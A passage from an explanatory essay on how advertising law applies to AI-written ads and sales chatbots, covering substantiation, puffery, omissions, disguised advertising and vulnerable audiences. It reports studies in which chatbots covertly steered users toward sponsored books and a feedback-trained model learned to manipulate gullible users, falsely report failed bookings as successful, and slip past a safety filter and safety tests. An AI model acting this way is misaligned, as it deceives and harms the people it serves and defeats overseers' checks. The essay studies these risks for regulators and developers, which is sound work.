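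The FTC found that POM had made both kinds of claim about heart disease, prostate cancer and erectile dysfunction. Experts testified that only a randomised controlled trial can show that a food treats or prevents such diseases. In these trials, researchers randomly assign people to receive the product or join a comparison group, so other differences between the groups tend to even out. The FTC concluded that none of the studies POM cited was good enough, and the D.C. Circuit upheld that finding.

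Some of POM's later advertisements called the studies "preliminary" or "promising". The FTC found that these words didn't change the ads' net impression when the rest of the text was so positive, and that "promising" was more praise than warning. A plain statement that the evidence was inconclusive might have changed that impression.

The FTC had barred POM from making any future claim about treating or preventing a disease without at least two randomised trials. POM won on this one point, as the court accepted a requirement of one trial but held the blanket requirement of two unconstitutional. It reasoned that a single large, well-run trial can sometimes settle a question, and that requiring a second could then keep useful, true information from consumers.

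The POM case shows why a company training a model can't rely only on checking its text against a list of product facts. If POM's list had included the 30% result but left out the two later trials, a model could have repeated the list accurately and still written a deceptive advertisement. The evidence behind the list must be strong enough to support the claim readers will take from the advertisement.

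### Is puffery really harmless?

Puffery needs no evidence because the law assumes consumers do not take it seriously. In 2000 a federal appeals court allowed the pizza chain Papa John's to advertise "better ingredients" because it considered the phrase puffery. The FTC also generally does not pursue subjective claims about taste or smell, for example.

Context can turn praise into a factual claim. When a company called its television antenna an "electronic miracle", the FTC refused to treat the phrase as puffery, because it appeared among grossly exaggerated claims about performance and made them more believable.

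The puffery rule assumes that vague praise has little effect on buyers, yet a study cited in *Persuasive Puffery* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2014) found such praise in 58% of 1,000 television advertisements. The paper also presents a mathematical model in which vague praise persuades even rational buyers, because a seller that praises one strength gives up the chance to praise another.

For example, shoppers expect a backpack to score 5 out of 10 for looks and 5 for durability. The seller calls it "gorgeous". Shoppers don't take that literally, but they suspect that a seller with an unusually tough backpack would have mentioned toughness. They raise their estimate for looks to 6 and lower the one for durability to 4.

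A shopper who gives looks 90% of the weight now values the backpack at 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 4 = 5.8, up from 5. A shopper with the opposite priorities values it at 4.2. If both buy only at 5.5 or above, the praise gains the seller a customer. If their threshold is 4.5, the praise loses one, because both would have bought without it. Puffery therefore helps most when a sale was unlikely without it.

This result is theoretical and depends on enough buyers drawing the right inference. Some experimental evidence supports the idea that people believe puffery. Chakraborty and Harbaugh cite a 1987 study by Kamins and Marks in which participants believed praise for one feature when the advertiser admitted that another was weak.

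In the theoretical model, buyers benefit from puffery because they learn something true about the product from what the seller chooses to praise. Training on clicks could remove that benefit. A language model would learn to call a backpack gorgeous if the word attracts clicks, whether or not looks are the backpack's main strength. Chakraborty and Harbaugh find that rational buyers ignore praise once a seller can tailor it to each buyer's preferences, but real buyers may be slower to adjust.

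The research leaves another justification for the puffery rule largely intact. In a 1957 case, the FTC described puffery as exaggeration "the truth or falsity of which cannot be precisely determined". No evidence could substantiate or disprove the claim that a backpack is gorgeous, for example. The rule is easier to defend as a limit on what regulators can judge than as a description of how buyers behave. But if a company penalised only false and unsupported claims in training, it would not discourage its model from using any amount of vague praise to persuade people.

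The line between puffery and a factual claim can be hard to draw. Sayyed argues that AI slogans such as "Like an expert in your pocket" are puffery, while the FTC, in its proposal, counts them as part of a promise about how the systems work. A survey with a control group could also help here by showing whether readers take a specific factual claim from the slogan.

### A pitch for an air purifier

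Suppose a company gives a trained model these facts about an imaginary air purifier:

- In a sealed test chamber of one cubic metre, it removed 99% of airborne pollen in an hour.
- In a furnished bedroom, it removed 40% in an hour.
- It is 20 centimetres wide and fits on a bedside table.
- It runs at 28 decibels, about as loud as a whisper.

The company has test results for all four and no other evidence. The model writes a pitch of five sentences:

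| Sentence | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Meet the loveliest thing in your bedroom." | Puffery | Nobody can test loveliness. |
| "In laboratory tests, it removed 99% of pollen in an hour." | Supported | The chamber test found this. |
| "So you can breathe that same clean air all night." | Implied and false | It applies the 99% to a bedroom, where the figure was 40%. |
| "It runs at a whisper-quiet 28 decibels." | Supported | The company measured the noise. |
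| "Allergy specialists recommend it." | Unsupported | The company has no evidence of any recommendation. |

A program that compares each sentence with the list should easily catch the last one. The third is harder to catch, since it contains no figure and is misleading only because of the sentence before it. As in Kraft's commercial, the word "so" implies that a true number applies to something it doesn't describe.

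Suppose the company removes both of those sentences and trains the model further, with a penalty for any sentence that the list doesn't support. The model might then write: "In laboratory tests, it removed 99% of pollen in an hour. It fits on your bedside table. At 28 decibels, it can run while you sleep." The list supports every sentence, but a reader could easily conclude that the purifier will clear 99% of the pollen from a bedroom within an hour, which is more than twice the true figure. Checking sentences one at a time can't find this error, because no single sentence states the false claim.

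The company could correct the impression by giving the bedroom figure just as prominently. But 40% is less attractive than 99%, so rewarding a model for clicks could teach it to leave the lower figure out. To catch the problem, the company would have to find out what readers believe about the purifier after reading the whole pitch and compare that with the facts.

### Every advertisement counts

The FTC applies its test to each advertisement separately. In Kraft's case, it found the implied comparison with imitation slices in one set of commercials but not in another set from the same campaign, which never mentioned imitations. In POM's case, the complaint covered 43 advertisements and other promotional items. The administrative law judge found 19 of them deceptive, and a majority of the commissioners found 36 deceptive, with a separate explanation for each. The 19 that the judge found deceptive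 were enough to justify an order against the company.

POM complained that the FTC had picked out its most aggressive advertisements. In response, the D.C. Circuit examined later ones and found them not meaningfully better. It did not ask how many honest advertisements POM had also published, and a mostly honest record would not have made a deceptive advertisement lawful.

Developers usually report a model's errors as an average, which can make a legal problem look small. In one of El and Zou's models, misrepresentation rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. If those rates applied to 640,000 versions of advertisements, roughly the number that advertisers created in Meta's test of AdLlama, the number of misleading versions would rise by about 2,050, from 14,590 to 16,640. The FTC could challenge any misleading version that met the three-part test, however accurate the other 97.4% were.

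## When does leaving something out mislead, including the model's own objective?

The purifier pitch misled readers by giving the pollen figure from the test chamber and leaving out the much lower one from the bedroom. But no advertisement has room for everything a buyer might want to know, so regulators need a way to tell misleading omissions from harmless ones. With a chatbot, the missing fact may be about the chatbot itself. For example, someone who asks for a book recommendation may not know that a publisher is paying to influence the answer.

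### Half-truths and silence

The FTC drew the main American distinction in *International Harvester Co.* (1984), a case about petrol-driven tractors. If a driver loosened the fuel cap while the tractor was hot, petrol could shoot out and catch fire. These fires badly burned several people and killed at least one. The company had known of the danger for years but had not adequately warned owners.

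The FTC distinguishes half-truths from pure omissions. In a half-truth, the seller says something about a subject but leaves out a fact buyers need to understand it correctly. In a pure omission, the seller says nothing about the subject, and nothing about the product or the sale suggests an answer. Of the two, the FTC treats only half-truths as deceptive, although a pure omission can still be unfair.

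Silence can also be deceptive if the sale itself implies a claim. For example, offering a tractor for sale implies that it is fit for normal use. The FTC found that the fires were too rare to make the tractors unfit, so the company's silence was not deceptive, but it was unfair because the injuries were severe and an effective warning would have cost little by comparison.

The FTC excluded pure omissions mainly because buyers may hold any number of mistaken beliefs about a product, and a seller cannot correct them all.

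Suppose the air purifier needs $160 of new filters every year. If a pitch doesn't mention running costs, that is probably a pure omission. If the pitch adds "Buy it once and breathe easily for years", leaving out the filters makes it a half-truth.

Sellers in the European Union have a wider duty. Article 7 of the UCPD prohibits leaving out material information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, if the omission is likely to change that decision. This applies even if the seller has said nothing on the subject. Article 7 makes some allowance for limited space and time, but once an advertisement gives a price and enough detail for someone to buy, certain information is always material, including the product's main characteristics, the total price and the seller's identity. In the United Kingdom, leaving material information out of such an advertisement is now unfair whether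 or not it would change anyone's decision.

A European regulator could therefore object to the missing filter costs even if nothing else in the pitch concerned money. A company training a model for that market would need to specify which facts the text must include, as well as which claims it must avoid.

Under Article 7, hiding a message's commercial purpose is also a misleading omission unless the context makes that purpose obvious.

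### Advertisements in disguise

The FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* (2015) contains a similar rule for the United States. An advertisement is deceptive if its format misleads reasonable people into thinking it is independent or impartial, and if that mistake is likely to affect what they do. The FTC reasons that people usually give a message more or less weight depending on who is behind it.

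In 1967, the FTC considered an early example, a newspaper column about local restaurants. The column described the chefs, meals and prices in the style of a feature article, but it was advertising. The FTC objected to the column's format, not to its claims about the food. It suggested printing "ADVERTISEMENT" nearby in clear type, but warned that an advertisement could imitate an article so exactly that the caption would be meaningless.

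In 1989 the FTC challenged "Consumer Challenge", a commercial for a brand of sunglasses that was presented as a television programme investigating whether they were an innovation or a "rip-off". The FTC later brought cases against websites that looked like news reports about weight-loss pills, including one with "Advertorial" in small print at the top.

The FTC's position on search engines is the closest analogy to a chatbot with a sponsor. People ordinarily expect a search engine to rank results by relevance to the query, using impartial criteria. If a company pays for a higher position and the search engine doesn't clearly disclose this, the ranking is deceptive. A 2019 amendment to the UCPD bans the same practice outright.

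According to the FTC, a deceptive first contact may break the law even if the buyer learns the truth before paying. The FTC cites a 1976 case in which encyclopedia sellers got into people's homes by posing as researchers or by offering to deliver prizes. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that recommends a sponsored product as neutral advice could be deceptive even if the payment page mentions the sponsor.

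### Choosing a book with a sponsored chatbot

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested how well a chatbot can promote products without its users noticing. In January and February 2026, they asked 2,012 regular eBook readers in the United States to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. A fifth of the books on display were randomly chosen to be "sponsored", so these were no better on average than the others, and someone choosing blindly would pick one about 20% of the time.

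Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. There were four versions of the chatbot:

- One showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally.
- One had instructions to persuade people to choose sponsored books.
- One had the same instructions, but participants received a warning that it would promote some books, and those books had a "Sponsored" label.
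- One had instructions to persuade people while hiding that it was doing so.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy | Change in share keeping the book once told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot, persuading | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chatbot, persuading, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
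| Chatbot, persuading and hiding it | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference by itself to the share of people who chose a sponsored book. Telling the chatbot to persuade people nearly tripled that share, compared with the search page. The results were similar for all five models.

Salvi and colleagues asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Each participant's detection score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no bias. Only 22.3% of participants who used the persuading chatbot reported any bias, but those who did usually named the right books. When the chatbot hid its intent, 14.6% reported bias.

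Participants could also give up their book for $1, and in every condition more than 60% did. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone choose again. With the persuading chatbots, the share who kept the book fell by about five percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. This is some evidence that the hidden promotion was material, though most of those who had kept the book still did.

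### Praise for some books and caveats for the rest

The chatbots rarely needed to lie outright. Salvi and colleagues compared how often the persuading chatbot used various techniques when describing sponsored and unsponsored books. Claims that the catalogue showed to be false, such as an invented award or an inflated rating, were only three percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books, while superlatives and emotional language were 96 points more common. The chatbot also wrote an average of 67 more words about each sponsored book.

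The chatbot's caveats and warnings were 55 points more common for unsponsored books than for sponsored ones, and its flat, minimal descriptions were 42 points more common. These two techniques were also the ones most strongly associated with users choosing a sponsored book. Other things being equal, a conversation in which the chatbot added caveats to every unsponsored book and to no sponsored ones was about 21 points more likely to end in a sponsored choice than one that treated both alike. The researchers didn't control which techniques the chatbot used, so something else about those conversations may explain part of the difference.

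The low rate of false claims excludes plausible claims about a book's reception or cultural importance that nobody could verify from the catalogue, which Salvi and colleagues counted separately. These were 43 points more common for sponsored books. They would count as fabrications by the standard of the training experiments. Some were probably true, since the models may have learned about well-known books during pretraining, but a bookseller that published them without checking would have no substantiation for them.

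Caveats are much harder to challenge one at a time. "The pace is slow in places" is an opinion, and may be a fair one. The shopper is misled because the chatbot appears impartial but looks for faults only in books that nobody has paid it to promote. An auditor would have to compare how the chatbot describes sponsored and unsponsored books across many conversations, because checking each description against the catalogue wouldn't reveal the bias.

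The researchers instructed these models to persuade but did not train them to. A company that trained a model with sponsored sales as the reward would not need to write such an instruction. Reinforcement learning could lead the model to praise some books and criticize others simply because that sells sponsored books, and the company might not know.

Such a reward might not teach the model to hide its intent, because the chatbot that did so sold fewer sponsored books than the one that didn't. But if the company also lowered the reward whenever a customer complained of bias, training could favour promotion that customers don't notice.

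### The FTC's proposal on steering

In July 2026 the FTC proposed treating some hidden aims as deceptive in themselves. Its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) concerns steering, which means training or instructing a model to pursue an aim other than the one its user asked for or expects.

According to the law firm Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, the FTC infers from AI companies' marketing a promise that their systems give the best answers they can. The FTC reasons that consumers therefore expect a system to pursue accuracy unless the company tells them otherwise. As evidence that consumers trust these systems, it cites one developer's finding that more than 90% of the time, people accept answers without checking them. On this reasoning, a company that deliberately steers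 its system towards a goal other than accuracy, without clear disclosure, is likely to be deceiving consumers.

The company's motive doesn't matter, even if it was trying to comply with a state law. Honest errors, including hallucinations, do not violate Section 5 on this theory, because the company was not pursuing a different aim.

The FTC is targeting ideological steering. One of its examples is a developer that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers to correct "historical injustices". Another concerns a Colorado law that the FTC says requires companies to avoid outputs that could disadvantage some groups.

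The FTC's proposed policy statement drew more than 300 comments, most of them critical, according to CyberScoop's *The FTC wants to regulate AI for ideological bias*. The comment period closed on July 31, and the Federal Register still listed the statement as a proposal at the end of August. Even a final version would not create new legal duties. A policy statement is normally an agency's least binding form of guidance, according to the law firm BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026). The FTC would still have to prove deception in each case.

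### Does the same reasoning cover a hidden sales target?

The FTC's reasoning also applies to hidden aims that aren't ideological. If people expect an assistant to answer the question they asked, a secret payment from a publisher violates that expectation as much as a secret political aim does. Sayyed, a former director of policy planning at the FTC, argues that the agency must either apply the principle to all undisclosed steering or narrow it using evidence of what consumers expect. He points out that the FTC exempts some refusals and cybersecurity limits without explaining why these aren't deceptive too.

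The FTC hardly needs the new theory for paid recommendations, because it could apply its existing position on search engines to an assistant that ranks products by payment while appearing to rank them by relevance.

The new theory would matter more for aims that don't involve paid ranking. Suppose a company earns the same commission on every phone its assistant sells, and trains the assistant on whether users buy one. A user asks whether a three-year-old phone needs replacing. The honest answer is no, but training rewards the assistant for saying yes. No manufacturer has paid for a better position, so the search engine rule doesn't fit well. But the assistant is still pursuing an aim that the user didn't ask for and probably doesn't expect.

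Whether leaving out a model's objective misleads people depends largely on what kind of system they think they are using. Shoppers expect a shop's own chatbot to promote its goods, as a human sales assistant would, but they may not expect it to favour brands that pay the shop extra. Advertisers use Meta's AdLlama to get clicks, and people who see the resulting text know they are reading an advertisement, so the model's aim is not hidden from anyone. The legal risk lies in what the text claims.

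### Objections to the proposal

Besides objections based on free speech, critics argue that the proposal doesn't fit the law of deception. Fentonmiller (2026) objects in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* that the FTC identifies no false advertisement or deceived consumer. The advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) argue that Section 5 covers claims *about* a product, not the content of an expressive product. They note that the FTC's earlier AI cases concerned claims about products, such as how accurately a tool detected AI-written text and whether a chatbot could replace a lawyer.

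The rules on disguised advertising provide a reply, at least for commercial steering. The restaurant column could have been deceptive even if every statement about the food was true, because readers were wrong about who was behind the column. An assistant that presents a paid recommendation as ordinary advice causes the same kind of mistake. The reply is weaker for ideological steering, because the FTC has no comparable line of cases there.

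Critics also say the FTC has not shown what consumers expect. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF point out that the FTC cites no survey, study of consumer understanding or complaint data, though it requires advertisers to substantiate their claims. They add that companies make different promises. The FTC's footnotes quote xAI describing its chatbot as "truth-seeking" and Anthropic describing its own as "safe, accurate, and secure".

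Sayyed argues that the 90% figure shows only that people rely on the answers. They might do so while expecting the system to balance accuracy against safety, legality and tone. The FTC itself accepts that AI systems often pursue several aims at once and that consumers may expect this.

The FTC could answer this objection with surveys that show people an assistant's recommendations and ask whether they think anyone paid for them. In the book experiment, more than three-quarters of those who talked to the persuading chatbot reported no bias, which suggests that many people would say no. But people can fail to notice bias without expecting impartiality, so the FTC would need to test that expectation directly.

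Two researchers at the R Street Institute, a think tank, told the FTC that deception would be hard to prove because most language models already carry disclosure statements about their outputs. That depends on what the statements cover. A notice that a chatbot can make mistakes, for example, doesn't disclose a sponsor.

Accuracy is also hard to define. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF accept that individual facts in an answer can be right or wrong, but see no clear way to call a whole language model accurate, just as they see none for a search engine's ranking method. Sayyed gives the example of advice about a marriage, which has no single best answer. He proposes limiting the theory to things someone can verify, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint or consulted the sources it named.

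With that limit, the theory could still cover a hidden commercial reward. Whether payment affected a recommendation is a factual question, even when the recommendation itself is a matter of taste, such as which novel to read next. Training records could show whether sponsored sales were part of the reward. An outside tester could assign sponsorship at random, as Salvi and colleagues did, and see whether the recommendations changed.

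### Can disclosure solve the problem?

Under the proposal, a company can avoid deception by telling people what its system is designed to prioritise. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the disclosure would have to be prominent and persistent enough to change what people expect. The book experiment casts doubt on whether an ordinary label would do this. Even with a warning and "Sponsored" labels, 55.5% of participants chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% without them.

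That difference was not statistically significant, but the experiment does not rule out a useful effect. Salvi and colleagues designed it to detect differences of about 10 points. Judging from their standard errors, the true effect could range from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1. They also tested the labelled chatbot about two weeks after the unlabelled one, on separately recruited participants, so small differences between the groups could have affected the comparison.

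A disclosure can also succeed legally without changing what anyone buys. If shoppers understand that a book is sponsored and choose it anyway, they have not been misled about the sponsorship. The detection question asked whether the chatbot was biased, so the low score of 35.1% does not establish that most people failed to understand the sponsorship. Someone who saw the labels and thought the advice was fair would have answered no and scored zero. A better test would be to ask people directly which books were sponsored and whether the sponsorship had influenced what the chatbot told them.

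A more basic reason to expect labels to fail is that they appear on the sponsored books, while the techniques most strongly associated with success appeared in the descriptions of the others. A shopper who discounts the praise for a sponsored novel may still believe the caveats about the unlabelled ones. The chatbot described the books in almost the same way when they were labelled, and it sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. The company would have to disclose that the chatbot had been told to make the unsponsored books less appealing to correct the whole impression.

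Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF would consider a different disclosure: requiring companies to publish the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation starts. They cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some transparency of this kind. In the book experiment, publishing the system prompt would have revealed the sponsor. But a model that learned to favour sponsored books through reinforcement learning could do so without being told to, and its system prompt might only instruct it to help people find a good book. A useful disclosure would have to cover what the company rewarded in training.

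Salvi and colleagues propose separating recommendations from commercial aims. Their neutral chatbot listed sponsored books first but was not told to promote them, and only 26.8% of people chose one. A bookseller could similarly sell the top positions and label them, while keeping sponsors' payments out of the reward for the model that writes the descriptions. The label would then disclose the only advantage the sponsor had bought.

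## How does the law protect vulnerable audiences, and can a model that adapts to each reader comply?

The test under Section 5 is what a reasonable consumer would take from an advertisement, but some people are much easier to mislead. A dying patient may believe in a promised cure that a doctor would dismiss. Advertising law has special rules for such audiences, and most of them assume that the seller decided whom to address. A chatbot, however, can write a different text for each reader, using whatever information it has about that reader.

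### From the credulous to the reasonable consumer

American advertising law once protected almost everyone. In the 1930s, a New York company sold about $1 million worth of "Rejuvenescence Cream", a make-up base that supposedly gave skin the texture of youth. The FTC ordered the company to drop the name because no cosmetic could do this. The company replied that no straight-thinking person would believe the claim. In *Charles of the Ritz Distributors Corp. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1944), the Second Circuit rejected that defence because the law protects "that vast multitude which includes the ignorant, the unthinking and the credulous".

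Almost any advertisement could violate that standard if it were applied strictly, since somebody will misread it. The FTC (1963) set a limit in a case against Heinz Kirchner, who sold an inflatable swimming aid to wear under a bathing suit and called it "invisible". The FTC reasoned that most buyers would take this to mean that other swimmers wouldn't notice it, and it dismissed the charge because there was no evidence that they would notice. It said that a seller of Danish pastry isn't liable just because a few people believe it all comes from Denmark. But it did find that Kirchner had falsely claimed the device would make anyone unsinkable, a claim that could endanger people who couldn't swim.

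The Kirchner opinion also made an exception for advertisements aimed at an especially susceptible group, such as children. In these cases, the FTC considers how the advertisement affects that group. The FTC's 1983 statement gives the elderly and the terminally ill as further examples. It cites a 1975 case about people who travelled for a non-existent operation, in which the complaint focused on the hopes of the seriously ill and their families.

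The standard is still how a *reasonable* member of the group would understand the advertisement, so it doesn't protect a sick person from every misreading. It can also reduce protection, since the FTC judges a drug advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know. The rule limits what sellers may tell vulnerable people but doesn't stop sellers from advertising to them. The FTC once tried to ban all advertising to children as unfair, but the FTC (2003) describes that attempt as overreaching.

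### The average consumer in Europe

European law starts from the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. The UCPD has two further rules for groups, one based on whom the seller addresses and the other on whom the practice affects (Strycharz and Duivenvoorde, 2021, *The exploitation of vulnerability through personalised marketing communication*).

Under Article 5(2), if a seller directs a practice at a particular group, the benchmark is the average member of that group. For a commercial shown just before a children's programme, a court would consider the average child watching.

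Article 5(3) can apply even if the seller addressed everyone. It covers practices likely to distort the behaviour "only of a clearly identifiable group" that is particularly vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, provided the seller could reasonably have foreseen the vulnerability (Better Regulation, *Article 5 Prohibition of unfair commercial practices*).

In 2024 an Italian case gave the EU Court of Justice a chance to reconsider its "average consumer" standard. The bank Compass Banca had offered customers a loan and an unrelated insurance policy to sign together. The insurance was optional, but Italy's competition authority found that customers widely saw the two as a single offer, and it fined the bank €4.7 million. On appeal, an Italian court asked the EU court whether the standard should reflect research on cognitive biases, predictable errors in how people judge and choose.

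The Court of Justice accepted that even a reasonably careful person can have cognitive biases. But a mere risk of bias does not make a practice unfair. The practice must be shown to have materially distorted the average consumer's behaviour in the particular circumstances. Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, consider this a rather high threshold. They also note that the court didn't respond to the Italian judges' suggestion that modern methods of influence call for stronger protection.

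The court added that the average consumer is not a statistical concept, and that national judges must use their own judgement to decide how such a person would typically react. *Who is the average consumer?* (2024), a commentary on the case, argues that judges are really deciding how much protection people ought to have. A company could therefore show a European court that its text misled very few readers and still lose.

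### Bereavement, debt and other circumstances

The United Kingdom's *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* also requires a foreseeable vulnerability, but it protects more people than Article 5(3). Since April 2025, a group can be vulnerable because of age, health, credulity or "the circumstances they are in". The law firm Browne Jacobson reports that the regulator's examples of such circumstances include mourning a loss and losing a job. The group doesn't have to be clearly identifiable, and the Act applies even if the practice also affects other people.

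This change matters for chatbots because people often tell them about their circumstances. A customer might tell a chatbot that her husband has just died when she asks it for a book on grief, whereas a bookseller's website may have no record of his death.

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act, in force since February 2025, separately prohibits AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system has the objective or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It covers the vulnerabilities of an individual as well as a group, and it doesn't require a misleading claim.

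The AI Act's requirement of significant harm probably excludes most ordinary purchases, such as a disappointing watch case. Selling an expensive loan to someone already deep in debt is more likely to violate the Act. Credulity isn't one of the vulnerabilities the Act lists, so a gullible person with no other disadvantage would have to rely on the UCPD for protection.

### When an average hides the harm

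Suppose an advertisement for an air purifier leads some people with severe asthma to think they can stop using their inhalers. People with severe asthma make up 5% of its readers, and it misleads 40% of them and nobody else. It therefore misleads 2% of all readers (0.05 × 0.40), far below the 10% to 15% that the court mentioned in the Firestone tyre case. If the FTC considers only readers with severe asthma, the figure is 40%, and the advertisement is clearly deceptive.

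An ordinary consumer survey could easily miss this. Suppose the company shows the advertisement to 1,000 people and an accurate version to another 1,000, then asks whether the purifier can replace an inhaler. About 10% of each sample would answer yes regardless of which version they read. The misleading version raises that share by 40 percentage points among readers with severe asthma.

| Readers | Wrong answers, accurate version | Wrong answers, misleading version |
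|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 120 (12%) |
| The 50 with severe asthma | 5 (10%) | 25 (50%) |

If the advertisement were harmless, chance would still produce a gap of two points or more between the full samples about 15% of the time, so the company might reasonably conclude that nothing was wrong. But the gap among the readers with asthma is far too large to be due to chance.

The company has to choose which groups to examine before it sees the results. If it examines 20 groups and uses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, a harmless advertisement will appear to mislead roughly one of them by chance. The company also has to recognize in advance that people with asthma are a group it should examine.

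### A chatbot that encouraged gullible users

A single misleading advertisement shows the same text to everyone, including people it doesn't fool. A language model could learn to write misleading text only for the people who will believe it.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this kind of adaptation. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, using other language models to simulate all the users. The experiment covered four situations:

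| Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|
| A user describes a temptation, such as drug use, and wants support | Encourage the harmful behaviour |
| A user wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Claim that the booking succeeded, or cast doubt on the trip |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks |
| A user asks a political question that reveals an opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

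At first, every simulated user's ratings rewarded this conduct. Williams and colleagues considered that least realistic for the conversations about temptation, which resembled therapy, so they repeated that part with a mixed population in which most users rewarded sensible advice and a minority rewarded encouragement. Before replying, the model received a short background on the user, which implied that users in the minority were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that everyone else was independent.

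Even when the minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while treating the rest appropriately. Giving everyone the same advice would have lost approval from one group or the other, so the model earned the most reward by telling them apart. Williams and colleagues report that the results held even when the background didn't describe anyone as gullible, which suggests that a model can use any detail that reliably predicts a user's feedback.

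This may have been easier in the simulation than it would be in practice. A language model wrote the backgrounds to order, so they probably separated the two groups more neatly than real customers' messages would. The 2% result also concerns harmful encouragement, not false claims about a product. The model learned to make false claims about bookings, but all users gave similar feedback in that situation.

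The courtroom experiments by Wei and colleagues don't fill this gap. They used separate training runs for neutral and stubborn listeners, so no model had to infer which kind it was facing.

The source of the reward also affects the risk. Many developers pay people to grade a model's replies. The model usually has no information about who will grade a particular reply, so it can learn only what works on graders in general. A sales chatbot trained on purchases gets its reward from the customer it is talking to, whose messages may reveal what will persuade them.

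### Safeguards that missed the problem

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the harmful conduct. The first, mixing standard safety examples into the training data, had little effect on the conversations about temptation, even when these examples made up 75% of the data.

They then had GPT-4o mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before the model could learn from them. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions of the filter worked best everywhere. In the booking situation, the filter stopped the model from claiming false successes. The model instead learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather, and the filter often let this through.

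Common safety tests also failed to reveal the problem. Williams and colleagues tested for toxic language and for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The model trained with 2% gullible users scored about the same as before training. Models also trained on the safety examples seemed safer on these tests, but they behaved hardly any better with susceptible users.

The tests failed because they didn't contain the details that triggered the bad conduct. A regulator who tested a chatbot by posing as an ordinary customer would have the same problem. Reading real conversations is more promising, but a small sample may not be enough. If the model misbehaves with 2% of users, a random sample of 100 conversations has about a 13% chance of including no bad ones. A larger sample would help only if the reviewer recognised the bad replies, and GPT-4o mini often missed the subtler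 ones.

### Does such a model target anyone?

An advertiser who buys time before a children's programme chooses an audience. If a company trained a sales chatbot as Williams and colleagues trained their model, the company would choose the reward and the information the model received, and the model would learn in training to target gullible customers without anyone having chosen them.

The FTC's 1983 statement is inconsistent about whether the group standard applies only when an advertiser chooses to target a group. Its summary applies the standard to a practice that "affects or is directed primarily to" a particular group, while the fuller discussion mentions only practices "targeted to a specific audience".

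One argument for looking only at the effect is that the group standard exists because people understand the same words differently. A seriously ill person is just as likely to believe a message about a miracle cure whether an algorithm or a marketing manager selected it. Deception under Section 5 also requires only that a practice be likely to mislead. If the group standard depended on a human choice, a company could avoid it by leaving the choice to a model. The AI Act prevents this for the vulnerabilities it covers by prohibiting exploitation that has either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour.

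A model that adapts to each reader also changes the percentage of an advertisement's audience that is misled. Suppose a purifier company's chatbot serves a million customers, makes the misleading claim about inhalers only to the 50,000 with severe asthma, and misleads 20,000 of them. That is still 2% of all customers, but it is 40% of the people who received the claim. Because the FTC judges each advertisement separately, 40% is the relevant figure, and the FTC might not need the group standard to show that the claim misled a significant minority. It would still need that standard if only an unusually trusting person would believe the claim.

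Article 5(3) and the UK Act both limit liability to vulnerabilities that a seller could reasonably be expected to foresee. This limit reflects the concern behind the Danish pastry example. Sellers can't anticipate every misunderstanding, and if they were liable for all of them, they might remove useful information or stop adapting their explanations to customers.

Strycharz and Duivenvoorde suggest that foreseeability may be easier to prove against companies that personalise their marketing, because their data may reveal who is vulnerable. They are less optimistic about identifying the group, because personalisation often combines many characteristics, such as age, location and past purchases, and the resulting group may have no obvious name. The Dutch consumer authority says one person can count as a target group when a seller personalises a message for that person alone. Strycharz and Duivenvoorde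 doubt that this fits the UCPD, which refers to groups.

A company could argue that it knew some customers were gullible but did not know its model had learned to recognise them. That defence is weak if the test is what the company could *reasonably be expected* to foresee, because research published in 2024 showed that training on users' reactions can teach a model to do this, and the company can compare what its model tells different customers. The defence is stronger if the model relied on an obscure combination of details that a careful check would have missed.

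Foreseeability seems the fairer test for a single advertisement that everyone sees, because the seller has not matched the message to the people it misleads. The test is harder to justify for a model trained on individual reactions, because the company set up the process that matched messages to people and may be the only one with the records needed to discover what the model learned.

### What can differ from one reader to the next?

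Adapting to the reader isn't unlawful in itself. According to Strycharz and Duivenvoorde, the UCPD doesn't generally require sellers to disclose that a message is personalised. Adaptation can also prevent deception, as when a chatbot explains the cost of replacement filters more simply to someone who seems confused.

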